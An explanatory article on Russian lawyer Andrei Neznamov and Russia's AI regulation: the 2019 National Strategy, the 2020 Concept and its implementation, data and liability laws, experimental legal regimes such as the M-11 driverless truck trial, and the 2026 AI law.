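# Andrei Neznamov on Russia's AI regulation concept and experimental legal regimes

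## Who Neznamov is and how he classifies AI regulation

Andrei Neznamov (also spelled Andrey) is a Russian lawyer who specialises in artificial intelligence and robotics regulation. He works at Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, and helped to draft the country's National Strategy for AI, which the president approved by decree in October 2019. In 2020 the government adopted a Concept for regulating AI and robotics, and parliament passed laws that let named companies test new technology under relaxed rules. A federal law on AI development, covering large foundation models, came only in July 2026. Neznamov has described much of this policy and argued for parts of it, chiefly in a 2019 article he wrote alone and a 2025 article he wrote with two Sberbank colleagues.

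### From robotics law to Sberbank

Neznamov holds a candidate's degree in law, roughly equivalent to a PhD. In early 2017, while working at the international law firm Dentons, he and his colleague Viktor Naumov started Robopravo, a non-profit research centre whose name means something like "robot law". Dentons (2017) described it as a virtual platform for experts that drafted legal texts and studied foreign rules on robots and AI.

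Neznamov, Chache and Churilova (2025), in *What is “Regulatory Path” for Russia?*, list three early attempts at a general AI law in Russia, which then had almost no AI legislation. The earliest was a robotics bill from December 2016, which Dentons drafted for the company of Dmitry Grishin, an investor and co-founder of Mail.ru. It would have amended the Civil Code so that a "robot-agent" could hold property, take on obligations in its own name and answer for them with that property. Naumov (2018), in *Вызову праву в условиях цифровой трансформации общества*, names himself and Vladislav Arkhipov as its authors, so Neznamov did not write it.

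He did co-write the next text on the list, the Model Convention on Robotics and Artificial Intelligence of November 2017. The full text appears in Robopravo's *Информационный бюллетень новостей и публикаций о регулировании робототехники и искусственного интеллекта* (2017), with Neznamov and Naumov named as authors on its title page, and Naumov's slides give the same two names. The 2025 article credits the convention only to the research centre and does not mention that one of its own authors ran the centre and co-wrote the convention.

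The convention has 42 articles, meant for voluntary use unless they became binding. Robots would have to keep a "black box" record of everything they do, and those that physically interact with people without a human directly in control would need an emergency off switch. Under Article 31, developers and their funders should presume that an AI technology is dangerous to people until someone shows otherwise. In Realnoe Vremya's interview *We must not allow to destroy mankind*, Neznamov said that laws must not hold technology back, but that lawyers had to step in even if the chance of "strong AI" destroying humanity was only 0.000001%. His 2019 article does not include the presumption of danger.

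The last entry, from 2018, is a study, not a draft law. Dentons carried it out under the government's digital economy programme, and it covers 50 jurisdictions in more than 300 pages. Naumov sums up its advice as "stimulation before regulation", which meant avoiding unjustified overregulation and making targeted changes to existing law instead of overhauling it. The study also found that the industry badly needed a single national strategy, and it recommended drafting, within a year, both that strategy and a federal law setting out the basics of robotics and AI legislation. Naumov says the study had eight authors but doesn't name them, so it would be unsafe to credit Neznamov with the advice.

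By the end of 2019 Neznamov was an executive director at Sberbank, in a centre that handled data for government bodies, and a senior researcher at the Institute of State and Law of the Russian Academy of Sciences. Neznamov (2019), in *Правовые аспекты реализации Национальной стратегии развития искусственного интеллекта до 2030 года*, writes that he was a co-developer of the National Strategy. ICT.Moscow's *Andrey Neznamov has been appointed chairman of the international group* (2020) reports his appointment as chairman of a consultation group in the Council of Europe's committee on AI and calls him a co-author of both the Strategy and the Concept. Neither he nor ICT.Moscow identifies the parts he drafted.

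In May 2022, Neznamov also became the first chairman of the commission that oversees Russia's voluntary AI code of ethics, according to the AI Alliance's *A Commission on AI Ethics has been established in Russia*. The Alliance is an industry body whose members include Sberbank, Yandex and VK. The code's signatories re-elected him in July 2024, by which time he headed Sberbank's Center for Human-Centered AI, according to the Alliance's *The new composition of the Commission* (2024).

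Sberbank has a direct interest in how the rules turn out because it is developing its own generative AI platform (Interfax, *Sberbank creating unit for developing generative AI*, 2025). Neznamov states in a footnote to the 2019 article that it gives his personal expert opinion, not the bank's official position.

### Hard law, soft law and the documents in between

Hard law means binding rules that the state can enforce, such as a statute on driverless cars with penalties for companies that ignore it. Soft law covers principles, codes and recommendations that guide conduct but carry no legal penalty. Neznamov and colleagues use the term for UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on the ethics of AI. The Russian code of ethics is also soft law, because companies join it by choice. In the 2022 AI Alliance announcement, Neznamov called Russia "one of the leaders in the field of so-called 'soft law'", referring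 to both the code and the tools for monitoring compliance.

A strategic planning document is a Russian state document that sets goals and tasks for government bodies and puts no direct duties on firms or citizens. The National Strategy is one, though its status is easy to misread because it took effect through a presidential decree and Neznamov himself calls it a "normative legal act". Ministries have to work towards its goals, but its call for simpler testing of AI products, for example, changes nothing for companies until parliament or the government adopts a binding rule.

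One such rule might create a regulatory sandbox, the international name for a supervised trial under relaxed rules. Russia's equivalent is the experimental legal regime, which lets named participants test a technology for a limited time while specified legal rules are relaxed or replaced. Setting one up requires hard law, even though its purpose is to lift some hard law temporarily. One such regime covers driverless trucks on the motorway between Moscow and St Petersburg.

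### Three models of regulation

Neznamov sorted countries' approaches to AI as of 2019 into three models, based on the kind of instrument each country mainly relied on. He refers readers to a monograph edited by Naumov for a fuller account.

In one model Neznamov describes, planning documents play the main role and directly binding rules have minimal "weight". He places China and a number of European countries in this group, and treats China and France as the classic cases.

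In other countries, binding rules matter more. These rules usually cover particular kinds of AI system, though Neznamov also sees attempts to regulate the whole industry at once. Such a country may also have a strategy, or it may simply pass laws on driverless cars or drones without one. His main example is South Korea.

The remaining model is a hybrid of planning documents and binding rules. Neznamov saw both the United States and the European Union leaning towards it. The United States regulated one problem at a time, while the EU chose comprehensive regulation, and he considered the EU the ideal example of that kind of hybrid.

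This classification sorts rules by legal form, regardless of how strict they are. South Korea can evidently count as a model of hard law even though its laws mostly support the industry. The 2019 article names no Korean statute, but a news report reprinted by Robopravo describes the country's 2008 law on smart robots, whose main declared aim was to stimulate robotics and which did not regulate AI in practice.

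France is also hard to classify because it belongs to the EU, whose regulations bind French companies directly. A developer in Paris could therefore face a planning-led national system and a hybrid European one at the same time. The article gives no test for weighing one approach against another, such as a count of binding acts. Neznamov classifies countries by his own judgement and acknowledges this, adding "in our view" almost every time he places one.

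The scheme also reflects when it was drawn up, before the EU passed its AI Act, which Neznamov and colleagues describe as universal and comprehensive. By 2025 they were applying the word "hybrid" to Russia itself, meaning a mix of statutory, ethical and technical rules.

In 2019 Neznamov grouped Russia with China and France as planning-led countries. He explains in a single sentence that Russia had almost no legal acts dealing specifically with AI, so its commitment to this model was understandable. This is a fair account of Russia's starting point, but it would be a weak argument for keeping the model, since a shortage of binding rules is part of what defines it and the article does not claim that planning-led countries get better results. A year earlier, the Dentons study had suggested drafting a strategy and a framework statute in parallel, which would have put Russia closer to the hybrid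 model.

### What the 2019 Strategy asked of regulation

If AI regulation was to rely mainly on planning documents, the Strategy's contents mattered a good deal. Neznamov thought it important that the Strategy named regulation as one of the main drivers of AI development, and he set out the seven tasks in its section on regulation.

The government's first task was to create favourable legal conditions for access to data, including through an experimental legal regime. This mainly meant anonymised data (personal data processed so that nobody can identify the person without additional information), and it extended to data collected by state bodies and medical organisations. The Strategy separately provided for special conditions of access to data, expressly including personal data, for research and for building AI systems.

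Under another task, the Strategy called for simpler procedures for testing and introducing AI products, and for legal permission for AI systems to make certain decisions on their own, even when a state body was performing its official functions. However, AI was not to make decisions that could infringe citizens' rights and lawful interests, and the state was not to delegate functions that protect the security of the population or the state. Neznamov lists these limits but does not discuss what would be the main difficulty, deciding who determines whether a given decision could infringe someone's rights.

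Three more tasks were economic: removing administrative barriers to the export of civilian AI products, setting up common standards and certification, and attracting investment, partly through targeted state funding. The last task was to develop ethical rules for human interaction with AI. Most of the list was meant to make AI easier to develop and use. The restraints are the two exceptions on automated decisions, the ethical rules and, depending on how they turned out, the standards.

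The Strategy also warns that excessive regulation could significantly slow the development and introduction of AI products. This warning comes directly after a statement that existing rules need adapting and ethical norms need working out, so it is hardly a call for no rules at all. Neznamov reports the warning and, as one of the Strategy's drafters, presumably agreed with it, but his article offers no evidence for it, such as an example of a technology that overregulation had held back.

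The Strategy defines AI as a set of technological solutions that can imitate human cognitive functions, including self-learning and finding solutions without a preset algorithm, and achieve results on specific tasks at least comparable to those of human intellectual work. The set includes computing and communications infrastructure, software and data-processing services. Neznamov stresses that the drafters intended this definition only for the Strategy, not as a universal one.

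A loose definition does little harm in a planning document, because nobody's liability depends on it. In a statute, the same words would determine which companies have to comply, and courts would often have to interpret a phrase like "comparable to human intellectual work". The Dentons study, in Naumov's summary, had been blunter, concluding that a universal definition of AI was inadvisable, if not impossible, and that each industry might need its own.

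Neznamov argues that the Strategy's seven principles all have a distinctly legal character and would influence the acts adopted to carry it out. Some protect people by upholding human rights, including the right to work, banning the use of AI to deliberately harm people, and requiring that AI's workings be explainable. Others are industrial policy. "Technological sovereignty" means giving preference to Russian technology, and the principle of competition forbids restricting competition between Russian organisations. Neznamov does not say what should happen when the principles conflict, for instance when a foreign system is explainable but its Russian alternative is not.

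He also searched the rest of the document for promises that might require changes in legislation. He found a simplified regime for pilot projects, priority access to public data platforms for Russian organisations and state bodies, storage of certain data mainly inside Russia, and easier compliance with labour and migration rules for foreign specialists. He complained that Russian lawyers had done almost nothing to prepare for this work, and that most of what they had published was either journalism or confined to isolated problems in one branch of law. Arkhipov and Naumov (2017) had made much the same complaint about robotics two years earlier in *Artificial intelligence and autonomous devices in legal context*.

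### The 2024 amendment

The president amended the Strategy heavily in February 2024. Neznamov and colleagues count 28 areas of regulation in the new version, compared with nine in the original. The 2019 article lists seven tasks, and the later article does not explain how it arrives at nine. The amendments added ten definitions, including "large foundation models", "large generative models" and "trustworthy AI". By 2030, Russia was to adapt the best foreign regulatory practice, remove excessive administrative barriers and gain a large influence on international rules.

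Access to data remained the main concern, with anonymisation as the key tool. The attention to large generative models, which produce text and images, was new. The amended Strategy called for removing unjustified restrictions on developing and using these models, enabling developers to train them on large volumes of data, and defining the limits of developers' responsibility. It also provided for making the adoption of AI a requirement for receiving subsidies, which would put pressure on organisations without regulating AI itself. However, the Strategy was a planning document, so a statute would still be needed to set the limits of developers' liability.

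## The 2020 Concept and what became of it

The government followed the Strategy with a more detailed plan for regulation. Prime Minister Mikhail Mishustin approved the Concept for the Development of Regulation of AI and Robotics to 2024 on 19 August 2020, by Order 2129-r. The order names no drafters. ICT.Moscow credits Neznamov as a co-author but does not mention any role for Sberbank as an institution.

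In ICT.Moscow's *Results of 2020* (December 2020), Neznamov said that Russia had worked on regulation faster and more thoroughly than most countries, and that almost no other country had such a detailed concept. The article gives his post at Sberbank but doesn't mention that he had helped to write the concept.

### Legal force and aims

The order approved the Concept and required federal ministries and agencies, along with the state space corporation Roscosmos, to be guided by it when making policy and drafting rules. It also gave them three months to send the economy ministry proposals for implementing the Concept under Digital Economy, a national programme that ran until the end of 2024. Like the Strategy, the Concept did not bind companies or parliament, so a ministry's bill could stall even if the ministry followed the Concept.

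The Concept's main aim is to stimulate the development and use of trustworthy and safe AI and robotics. Ministries were to lay the foundations of regulation with "mainly stimulating" rules, find the legal barriers that held developers back, and build a national system of standards and conformity assessment. According to ICT.Moscow's *Concept for the regulation of Artificial Intelligence and robotics until 2024* (2020), Mishustin told a government meeting that the Concept would help remove barriers in fields from medicine to space, and that the technology had to be safe for people. The drafters concede that views on the right balance of interests differ widely, and they leave some of the most disputed questions open.

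### When the state may restrict AI

The Concept permits restrictions only where the risk is high, but it describes that risk in two ways. Its principles require an objectively high risk of harm to the people involved, to human rights, or to the interests of society and the state. A few paragraphs later, it allows the state to limit the development and operation of AI only where there is a high risk to citizens' life and health, apart from a separate ban on uses that clearly threaten defence or state security. Recruitment software that rejects applicants because of their ethnicity could meet the first test but not the second, so a ministry that wanted to regulate the software and a company that opposed the regulation could both cite the Concept.

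Officials are supposed to weigh the size and likelihood of the harm against the technology's expected benefits when deciding on a particular rule. This ordinary cost-benefit reasoning is in some tension with the Concept's ethical norms, which put human wellbeing and safety above every other aim. Those norms also require human control of AI, though only as far as the system's intended autonomy and other circumstances allow.

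Buryaga, Djuzhoma and Artemenko (2025), in *Shaping Artificial Intelligence Regulatory Model*, read the Concept as favouring incentives and treating restrictions based merely on the use of AI as unacceptable. This is right about the Concept's general direction, though the Concept makes an exception for high risk.

The Concept is much more relaxed than the 2017 Model Convention, which included a presumption of danger. The convention's emergency switch and "black box" recorder reappear in a passage on consumer products, but officials were only to work out whether potentially harmful systems needed such features, and in which cases. The same passage advises against any additional restrictions on consumer AI before 2024.

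### Data, liability and other open problems

The 2020 Concept describes a lack of public trust as one of the main obstacles to wider use of AI. It then lists problems that no country had clearly solved, including how to protect personal data while using it to train AI, who is liable for harm, which decisions the law may delegate to a machine, and what to do when nobody can fully explain a system's decision.

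The Concept calls for a freer legal regime for anonymised data, provided there are safeguards for the people concerned, and for clearer rules on consent when researchers use personal data to train AI. It also raises the possibility of letting doctors, banks, telecoms companies and lawyers pass confidential information to outside firms for processing, which matters for anyone selling cloud-based AI.

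According to the Concept, the technology of 2020 did not call for radical changes to the rules on liability, only gradual work on particular elements. This work was to cover civil, criminal and administrative liability for harm caused by highly autonomous systems. The questions were who should be liable, whether the rules on liability without fault needed changing, and whether insurance or compensation funds could pay the victims.

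The Concept describes insurance for AI as either impossible to obtain or unreasonably expensive because the law had no specific provisions on it. Compulsory insurance might replace other kinds of regulation, but insurers would need statistics to set their prices, and according to the Concept, legal and technical rules would come before those statistics. The Concept does not specify what should happen to injured people in the meantime.

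Russian law did not protect works that AI produced without a human creative contribution. The drafters ask whether the law should protect them, who would own the rights, and when developers may train AI on other people's works, but they don't answer these questions. They were firmer on definitions, advising that until 2024 lawmakers should, if possible, avoid a single legal definition of AI for all industries and use definitions from standards or the relevant field. The Dentons study had given similar advice in 2018.

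### Particular sectors

The Concept attributes slow progress in healthcare to unclear liability, a shortage of usable medical data, and doubt over whether programs such as chatbots count as medical devices. Registration took too long, and its rules did not suit software that needs regular updates.

For government services, the drafters wanted to start with uses that involve no critical decisions. They also wanted a way to review decisions made with AI, and checks for discrimination and selective law enforcement. The chapter on "smart cities" is much less careful. It calls for removing barriers to video surveillance with biometric identification, and for having people set goals and supervise instead of taking part in individual decisions. It does not repeat the checks for discrimination, although a mistaken identification by a police camera could do more harm than a mistake in handling a routine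 application.

In transport, the main complaint was that Russian law mostly prohibited or severely limited vehicles operating without a person. The Concept calls for clearer rules on testing driverless cars and an eventual move from experiments to permanent use. In finance, by contrast, wide use of experimental legal regimes is itself the goal, and new restrictions should come only after a full assessment of their effects, including trials. But the order doesn't instruct the Bank of Russia, which regulates much of that sector.

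### From a stated task to an adopted act

The Concept expects new legal acts in seven broad areas by 2024, but it doesn't set a deadline or name a responsible ministry for individual tasks. It suggests that the government draw up a plan listing the most urgent acts. In TASS's *Top economic official says global expertise to aid in AI rollout*, deputy economy minister Oksana Tarasenko described such a plan, which was still being prepared. It included about 80 acts. Some were general, covering matters such as personal data and civil liability, and others would remove barriers in particular industries. The ministry hoped to approve the plan around the end of 2020.

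In principle, then, the Concept states a task, the plan assigns it to a ministry, the ministry drafts a bill or a standard, and parliament, the government or an agency adopts it. For liability the process took almost four years, and it needed repeated pushes from the president, as Neznamov and colleagues describe:

- **August 2020:** the Concept calls for further work on liability for harm caused by highly autonomous AI.
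- **December 2021:** after an AI conference, the president instructs the government (in list Pr-2371) to improve the experimental legal regimes, with attention to identifying who is responsible for harm, and to develop a common approach to liability insurance.
- **September 2023:** another list, Pr-1770, asks the government to consider how to divide liability for developing and using AI, including complex neural networks.
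- **After November 2023:** following the next conference, the president tells the government to work with the State Duma, the lower house of parliament, on amendments covering harm from both the testing and the use of AI.
- **July 2024:** Law 169-FZ amends the law on experimental legal regimes.

The amendment is narrower than the plans that preceded it, as it applies only to the experimental legal regimes. The Concept covered highly autonomous AI in general and three branches of law, and the president's last instruction covered use as well as testing. If a hospital bought a diagnostic system on the open market and the system missed a tumour, the new rules would not apply to the patient's case.

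The Concept's proposals on data followed a similar course. In December 2020 Neznamov complained to ICT.Moscow that provisions on anonymisation had been dropped from a bill before it reached the Duma. Parliament passed an anonymisation law only in August 2024, after three more presidential instructions. The law allows the digital ministry to require organisations to anonymise personal data and upload it to a state information system, and developers can work with the data only inside that system. This gives developers a legal source of data, but the Concept had proposed a freer and more general regime.

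Driverless cars fared worse. In the same interview Neznamov said the field had achieved no significant results in 2020. ICT.Moscow, citing the news site The Bell, attributed the delay to a dispute between the transport and industry ministries over which would regulate the market. The Concept had already called for a way to coordinate ministries with overlapping powers, perhaps by making AI policy a separate function of government. By mid-2025 a general law on driverless vehicles was still a draft, according to Neznamov and colleagues.

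### Standards and voluntary certification

Progress was easier where no statute was needed. Neznamov told ICT.Moscow that technical standards are a kind of alternative or supplement to law, suited to details that would be impractical to put in a statute. The Concept similarly favors voluntary certification, allowing compulsory certification only in exceptional cases and only once the relevant standards exist.

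Rosstandart, the federal standards agency, had set up a technical committee on AI, TC 164, in 2019. Its chairman, Sergey Garbuk, told ICT.Moscow that the committee's programme for 2021–2024 originally included 217 standards. The version that officials approved in December 2023 had 131, in areas from health and education to water transport. *Regulatory*, an undated page that appears to be a copy of Russia's national AI portal, describes a programme of at least 111 standards and reports that 100 national standards were approved in 2021–2024.

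Rosstandart has also registered Intellimetrics, which Neznamov and colleagues describe as Russia's first voluntary certification system for AI across industries. It tests algorithms against TC 164's standards to check whether they work as advertised and suit a particular setting. Certification of AI is not compulsory, so a developer with a weak product can avoid testing unless customers start to insist on a certificate.

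### How much of the Concept was carried out?

Neznamov and colleagues, who call the Concept the "Framework" in English, see in it a future system of statutory, ethical and technical regulation. They say that "more than half" of its provisions had been complied with by late 2024, but they give no exact percentage or source and don't explain how the figure was calculated.

The share of the Concept that has been carried out would be difficult to calculate, because the Concept is not a numbered list of measures and many of its provisions call only for officials to "work through" a question or to clarify something "where necessary". A reader could count liability as done because parliament passed Law 169-FZ, or as mostly undone because that law covers only experiments. The economy ministry's list of about 80 acts would be a better basis for a count, but the article doesn't use it.

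Another doubt is that some of the article's examples predate the Concept. The first "implemented" provision is Law 258-FZ, the general law on experimental legal regimes, which dates from 31 July 2020, nineteen days before the government approved the Concept. The article then describes two even older measures, a Moscow law of April 2020 and a health ministry order of 7 July 2020. Including Law 258-FZ is partly defensible, because it needed further acts before it could work properly, and these came later. Even so, the Concept cannot have caused a law that preceded it. Some of its tasks were already under way when it was drafted, and counting these as results makes the Concept look more effective than it was.

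Standards are the easiest part to check. The 100 approved standards are 46% of the 217 first planned, 76% of the 131 in the later programme and 90% of the 111 on the portal page. "More than half" is therefore false for the first total and true for the other two, though the totals may not cover exactly the same kinds of standard.

The claim could well be right as a rough impression. The article describes real changes in health, data and testing, but it mentions no act on the ownership of AI-generated works or on criminal liability. The claim is also partly Neznamov's assessment of his own work. Even if the article's figure is right, a large part of the Concept may have been unfinished when it expired.

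Neznamov and colleagues also cite surveys of people interested in AI development, in which the share who saw regulation as a major obstacle fell from 35% in 2021 to 22% in 2023. This drop is better evidence of the effect on developers than a count of provisions would be, though it doesn't prove that the Concept was the cause. Regulation was evidently not the main worry for most respondents even in 2021.

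### Expiry and the missing successor

The Concept expired on 31 December 2024, as the Digital Economy programme was ending. Laws and standards adopted under the Concept stayed in force, and the amended Strategy still set goals for regulation, but ministries lost the document that turned those goals into tasks for each sector. Neznamov and colleagues argue that Russia will not build a comprehensive regulatory system unless it keeps identifying legal barriers and adopts a vision of how regulation should develop.

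They credit the AI Alliance, of which Sberbank is a member, with a draft replacement for the Concept that runs to 2030. In August, www1.ru (2025) reported that the digital ministry had prepared the draft jointly with the Alliance and would send it to other government departments for approval after consulting experts and industry. By either account, companies that the future rules would affect had a large part in writing the draft. The 2020 Concept had called for developers to be actively involved in drafting legal acts.

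The draft sets out principles for future laws but proposes no specific laws, according to PLUSworld's *Draft development concept 2030 prepared to regulate relations in AI technologies* (2025). Most of the principles are familiar, such as a human-centred approach, technological sovereignty and a ban on harming people. Respect for a person's free will is now a separate principle, as is preventing the "anthropomorphization" of technology (treating machines as if they were human).

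There is no sign that the government has adopted the draft, and in 2026 it turned to legislation. In March the digital ministry published a framework bill on the use of AI and invited comments until 15 April, according to the law firm KKMP's *Минцифры представило законопроект о регулировании искусственного интеллекта в России* (2026). In June the government sent the Duma a bill with a different title, on support for the development of AI technologies. Kapranov and Samusenko's *Правительство внесло в Госдуму законопроект о поддержке нейросетей* (2026) reports that deputy prime minister Dmitry Grigorenko called it the starting point for a legal framework. The Duma had passed the bill by 9 July, according to CNews's *Как в России будут регулировать искусственный интеллект для поддержки духовно-нравственных ценностей* (2026), and it became the 2026 AI law.

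Grigorenko said that one of the bill's main purposes was to put a basic definition of AI into Russian law. The Concept had advised against a single definition, but it covered only the period to 2024, and no successor was in place. In November 2026 the government also had a draft national plan for introducing AI, separate from the draft Concept to 2030. *Правительство России подготовило проект национального плана внедрения ИИ* (Moskva 24, 2026) describes the plan as a practical tool for making industries more competitive.

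## How the experimental legal regimes work

General rules on AI were slow to arrive, but some companies could already test the technology under special rules. Parliament passed two laws for this purpose in 2020. Law 123-FZ of 24 April covers AI in Moscow, and Law 258-FZ of 31 July covers a wide range of digital technologies across the country.

### The Moscow experiment

The Moscow experiment was to run from 1 July 2020 to 1 July 2025, according to Clifford Chance's *Moscow Acts as Test-bed for Russian AI Regulation* (2020). The law defines AI in nearly the same words as the National Strategy, so a loose definition written for a planning document ended up in a statute. This probably did little harm, since the definition helped decide who could volunteer for an experiment rather than who would face penalties.

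Joining the Moscow experiment was fairly simple. Bankovskiy, Shurmina, Danshina and colleagues (2020), in *Experimental AI regime to be introduced in Moscow*, explain that a company or sole trader had to be registered in Moscow, work on AI or sell it, and have no outstanding convictions for economic or other serious crimes. It then applied to join a special register. Moscow City Hall set the conditions for developing and using AI. A coordination council was to monitor the experiment and advise the federal government on whether to change Russian law afterwards. But City Hall, which ran the experiment, also wrote the council's rules in coordination with the federal government.

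Participants mainly gained access to data. The law amended Russia's personal data statute to let them process anonymised data, including health data, without asking the people concerned. City Hall could also decide when owners of video cameras were allowed to hand over images. Bankovskiy and colleagues expected large IT companies working on medicine, city infrastructure and face recognition to take part.

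In return, participants had to store the data in Moscow and could not pass it to outsiders, and City Hall needed the communications ministry's approval for its rules on processing. Gowling WLG's *A new experimental legal framework in Russia shows the perils and promise* is sceptical of these protections. The law firm points out that requiring data to stay in one city fits badly with cloud storage, and that the law didn't settle how participants would erase data or who would be liable if anonymisation failed. Liability is the most serious of these problems, because removing a name is often not enough to make a record anonymous. A hospital record that gives a patient's age, district and rare diagnosis might still identify them.

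A bill in the State Duma proposed delaying the law, and so the start of the experiment, until July 2025, the month the experiment was due to end. The delay was meant to allow time to clarify the rules on anonymised data, and the bill cited public concern about tracking and facial recognition.

### After July 2025

Parliament instead widened access to data. Law 233-FZ of August 2024, the general law on anonymisation, also amended the Moscow law. According to DataGuidance, the amendments let organisations in Moscow send anonymised data, including images of faces and recordings of voices, to a regional information system without people's consent. Nobody may process the resulting datasets if this could harm people's health, violate their rights or "insult" morality, among other things.

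Olifirenko (2025), a data protection specialist and master's student, wrote a legal analysis of this special treatment of faces and voices. The issue matters because a face itself identifies someone. A developer could blur an image until nobody can recognise the person, but the image would then be of little use for training a face recognition system.

Most of Law 233-FZ, which added new data rules to the Moscow law, took effect on 1 September 2025, two months after the Moscow experiment was originally due to end. Parliament is unlikely to have added rules to a law it expected to lapse before they applied, so it evidently meant at least this part of the Moscow law to continue. It is unclear whether parliament formally extended the experiment or let it end.

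Neznamov and colleagues describe the Moscow regime in the present tense and do not mention its end date, although they were still consulting web pages for their article in late July 2025. They write that its purpose was to make the city "a driver of innovations and nationwide focal point for AI developers". Technologies with a proven benefit would become mandatory in Moscow and then spread elsewhere. These are the law's aims, and the article names no participant, product or legal change that came out of the experiment.

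Russian legal studies of the experiment don't settle the matter either. *Экспериментальное правовое регулирование в сфере искусственного интеллекта в России*, an article in the repository of RUDN University in Moscow, covers legal provisions, as Olifirenko does. It examines the statute and the government resolution implementing it. After five years, there should be more evidence of the work of a coordination council required to advise on changing the law.

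### From proposal to decision under the national law

The national law works differently, because it does not itself create a trial. It sets out a procedure for creating many separate ones, in fields such as medicine, transport, agriculture, construction, industry and public services. Under Law 258-FZ, as amended in July 2021, the procedure has five main steps:

1. A company, sole trader or state body sends the economy ministry a proposal, with a draft programme for the trial, an assessment of the risks and measures to reduce them. The ministry has 15 working days to check that the applicant qualifies. Foreign companies do not, and neither do firms with large tax debts.
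2. The ministry responsible for the field and an organisation representing business have 25 working days to give their opinions. If the trial would take place in a single region, the regional government gives one too. The economy ministry then has another 15 working days to reach its own view.
3. If all the official bodies object, the proposal fails. If they all agree, it goes to the government. If they disagree, a coordinating body tries to settle the dispute and rejects the proposal if it can't. This stage should take no more than 30 working days.
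4. The government approves the trial by resolution. The attached programme names the participants, the area and the duration. It lists the legal rules that will not apply and any that replace them, and it sets the indicators for judging the results.
5. At least 70 working days before a trial of more than a year ends, the participants report on it. The economy ministry consults the other reviewers, holds a public discussion and concludes whether the special rules are fit to become general ones. If they are, the government either decides to change the general law or extends the trial by a year.

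The time limits for approval add up to 85 working days, or about four months, if nobody asks for revisions. In finance, the Bank of Russia takes the government's place.

The rules for ending an experimental regime are less well designed than the rules for starting one. When the government decides to change the general law, participants can continue until the new rules take effect, but for no more than one extra year. That may well be too short, given how long the amendments on liability took. A trucking company could complete a successful trial of driverless trucks and lose its permission to run them while officials were still drafting the permanent rules.

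The whole system was also delayed because a trial programme can set aside a federal statute only if that statute expressly allows it. Law 258-FZ took effect in January 2021, but Gowling WLG warned that trials could not begin immediately unless parliament also adjusted the laws for each sector. Parliament did so in July 2021 with Law 331-FZ, which Neznamov and colleagues call the "satellite law". It made trials possible for driverless taxis, heavy cargo drones, telemedicine and the analysis of large sets of health and economic data.

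### Who consents to a trial

Law 258-FZ requires participants to tell customers how the special rules differ from the ordinary ones. Anyone who then uses the service counts as having agreed to the special rules. For public services, people must also be told how to get the same service outside the trial.

This works reasonably well for someone ordering a driverless taxi, but much less well for a pedestrian who crosses the road in front of it. The participant only has to notify outsiders whose rights a trial may affect, for example by putting up signs at the entrance to the test area, and those outsiders have no way to refuse.

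Some protections are firmer. The economy ministry can remove a participant that breaks the programme's rules more than twice in a year or commits more than one gross violation. The government can end a trial early if it reveals unforeseen risks that the participant cannot remove. The law also excludes activities with a high risk of damage to the "vital interests" of people, society or the state. It gives examples, such as protecting state secrets, but sets no threshold for danger to the public. Officials have evidently decided that the risk from driverless heavy trucks on a motorway is not high enough to exclude them.

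### How the two laws differ

| | Moscow law (123-FZ) | National law (258-FZ) |
|---|---|---|
| Territory | Moscow | All of Russia, but each trial normally has its own area |
| Technology | AI | Digital technologies on an official list, including AI |
| How a trial starts | The statute created a single experiment | The government approves each trial after a review |
| How companies join | They apply for a place on a register | The programme names them or lets them join later |
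| Who sets the detailed rules | Moscow City Hall | The federal government, or the Bank of Russia in finance |
| Duration | Five years | Up to three years, plus an extension; five under amendments of 2026 |

The Moscow law was easier for companies, but it gave the city wide discretion. Under the national law, anyone can in principle read a trial's programme and see which rules do not apply to it. The two laws overlap in Moscow, and Gowling WLG noted in an early assessment that lawmakers still had to work out which would prevail.

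Until June 2026, national law allowed a trial only if existing rules blocked an innovation or made it much harder to introduce. On 10 June, the Duma voted to drop this condition and raise the maximum duration of a trial from three years to five, according to Prime's *Госдума упростила внедрение экспериментальных режимов в цифровой сфере* (2026). The upper house approved the bill a week later, according to RAPSI's *Эксперименты с цифровыми инновациями разрешат без правового барьера* (2026).

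Maxim Topilin, who chairs the Duma's economic policy committee, said the old condition had confined AI trials to narrow fields with established rules. Trials could now cover, for example, driverless vehicles at airports and the processing of industrial data, he said. The longer term should also mean that fewer trials expire before the permanent rules are ready.

However, dropping the condition changes the purpose of an experimental legal regime. If no rule blocks a company, the programme has nothing to relax and can only add temporary rules or officially approve something that was not forbidden. This could help a company that fears regulators will object later. It also makes the regime more like ordinary regulation, except that the affected companies propose the rules.

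In July the economy ministry proposed adding robotics, self-propelled machines and the "bioeconomy" to the permitted fields, according to Kommersant's *Роботов запустят в песочницу* (2026). The bioeconomy would include some genetic engineering, which may conflict with the law's exclusion of high-risk activities.

### Driverless trucks on the M-11

The government approved a trial of driverless trucks by Resolution 1849 on 17 October 2022. Neznamov and colleagues say the trial covers the M-11 motorway between Moscow and St Petersburg, the M-12 and Moscow's Central Ring Motorway. The participants are the truck maker KAMAZ, the technology companies Avtotekh and StarLine, the haulier Globaltruck Logistic and the logistics operations of the retailers Magnit and X5. The state road company Avtodor runs the infrastructure.

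The trial was to last three years, the legal maximum at the time. By law, a trial starts by default 20 working days after the government issues its resolution, so this one would have begun around mid-November 2022 and expired in November 2025 unless the government extended it.

The 2025 article does not list the trucks' exemptions, but a separate trial for Yandex gives an idea of how the rules are relaxed. In certain parts of Moscow, the technology centre of Innopolis and the Sirius federal territory, Yandex's cars need a test driver in the driver's or front passenger seat. They can drive with nobody inside only in Innopolis and the Skolkovo innovation centre, where a human operator controls them remotely.

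The truck trial had not led to a general law on driverless vehicles by mid-2025. The economy ministry counted only one completed trial of any kind in 2025, and it was in medicine, so the government presumably extended the truck trial beyond its first three years.

### The number of trials and their results

Neznamov and colleagues counted 16 regimes in 2025, most of them in transport and health, but the figure has since risen. First deputy economy minister Maxim Kolesnikov told a parliamentary committee in July 2026 that 19 had been running in 2025, according to Grudtsinov's *Комитет Совфеда рассмотрел доклад о реализации экспериментальных правовых режимов* (2026). They involved more than 250 companies and sole traders, and more than 250,000 members of the public had taken part, for example by riding in a driverless taxi or consulting a doctor remotely.

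The completed trial tested "personal medical assistants", which let doctors monitor patients' health remotely. Officials judged it a success and decided to change the general rules so that patients could use remote monitoring. The mechanism worked as its designers intended in this trial, but this was a single case nearly five years after Law 258-FZ took effect.

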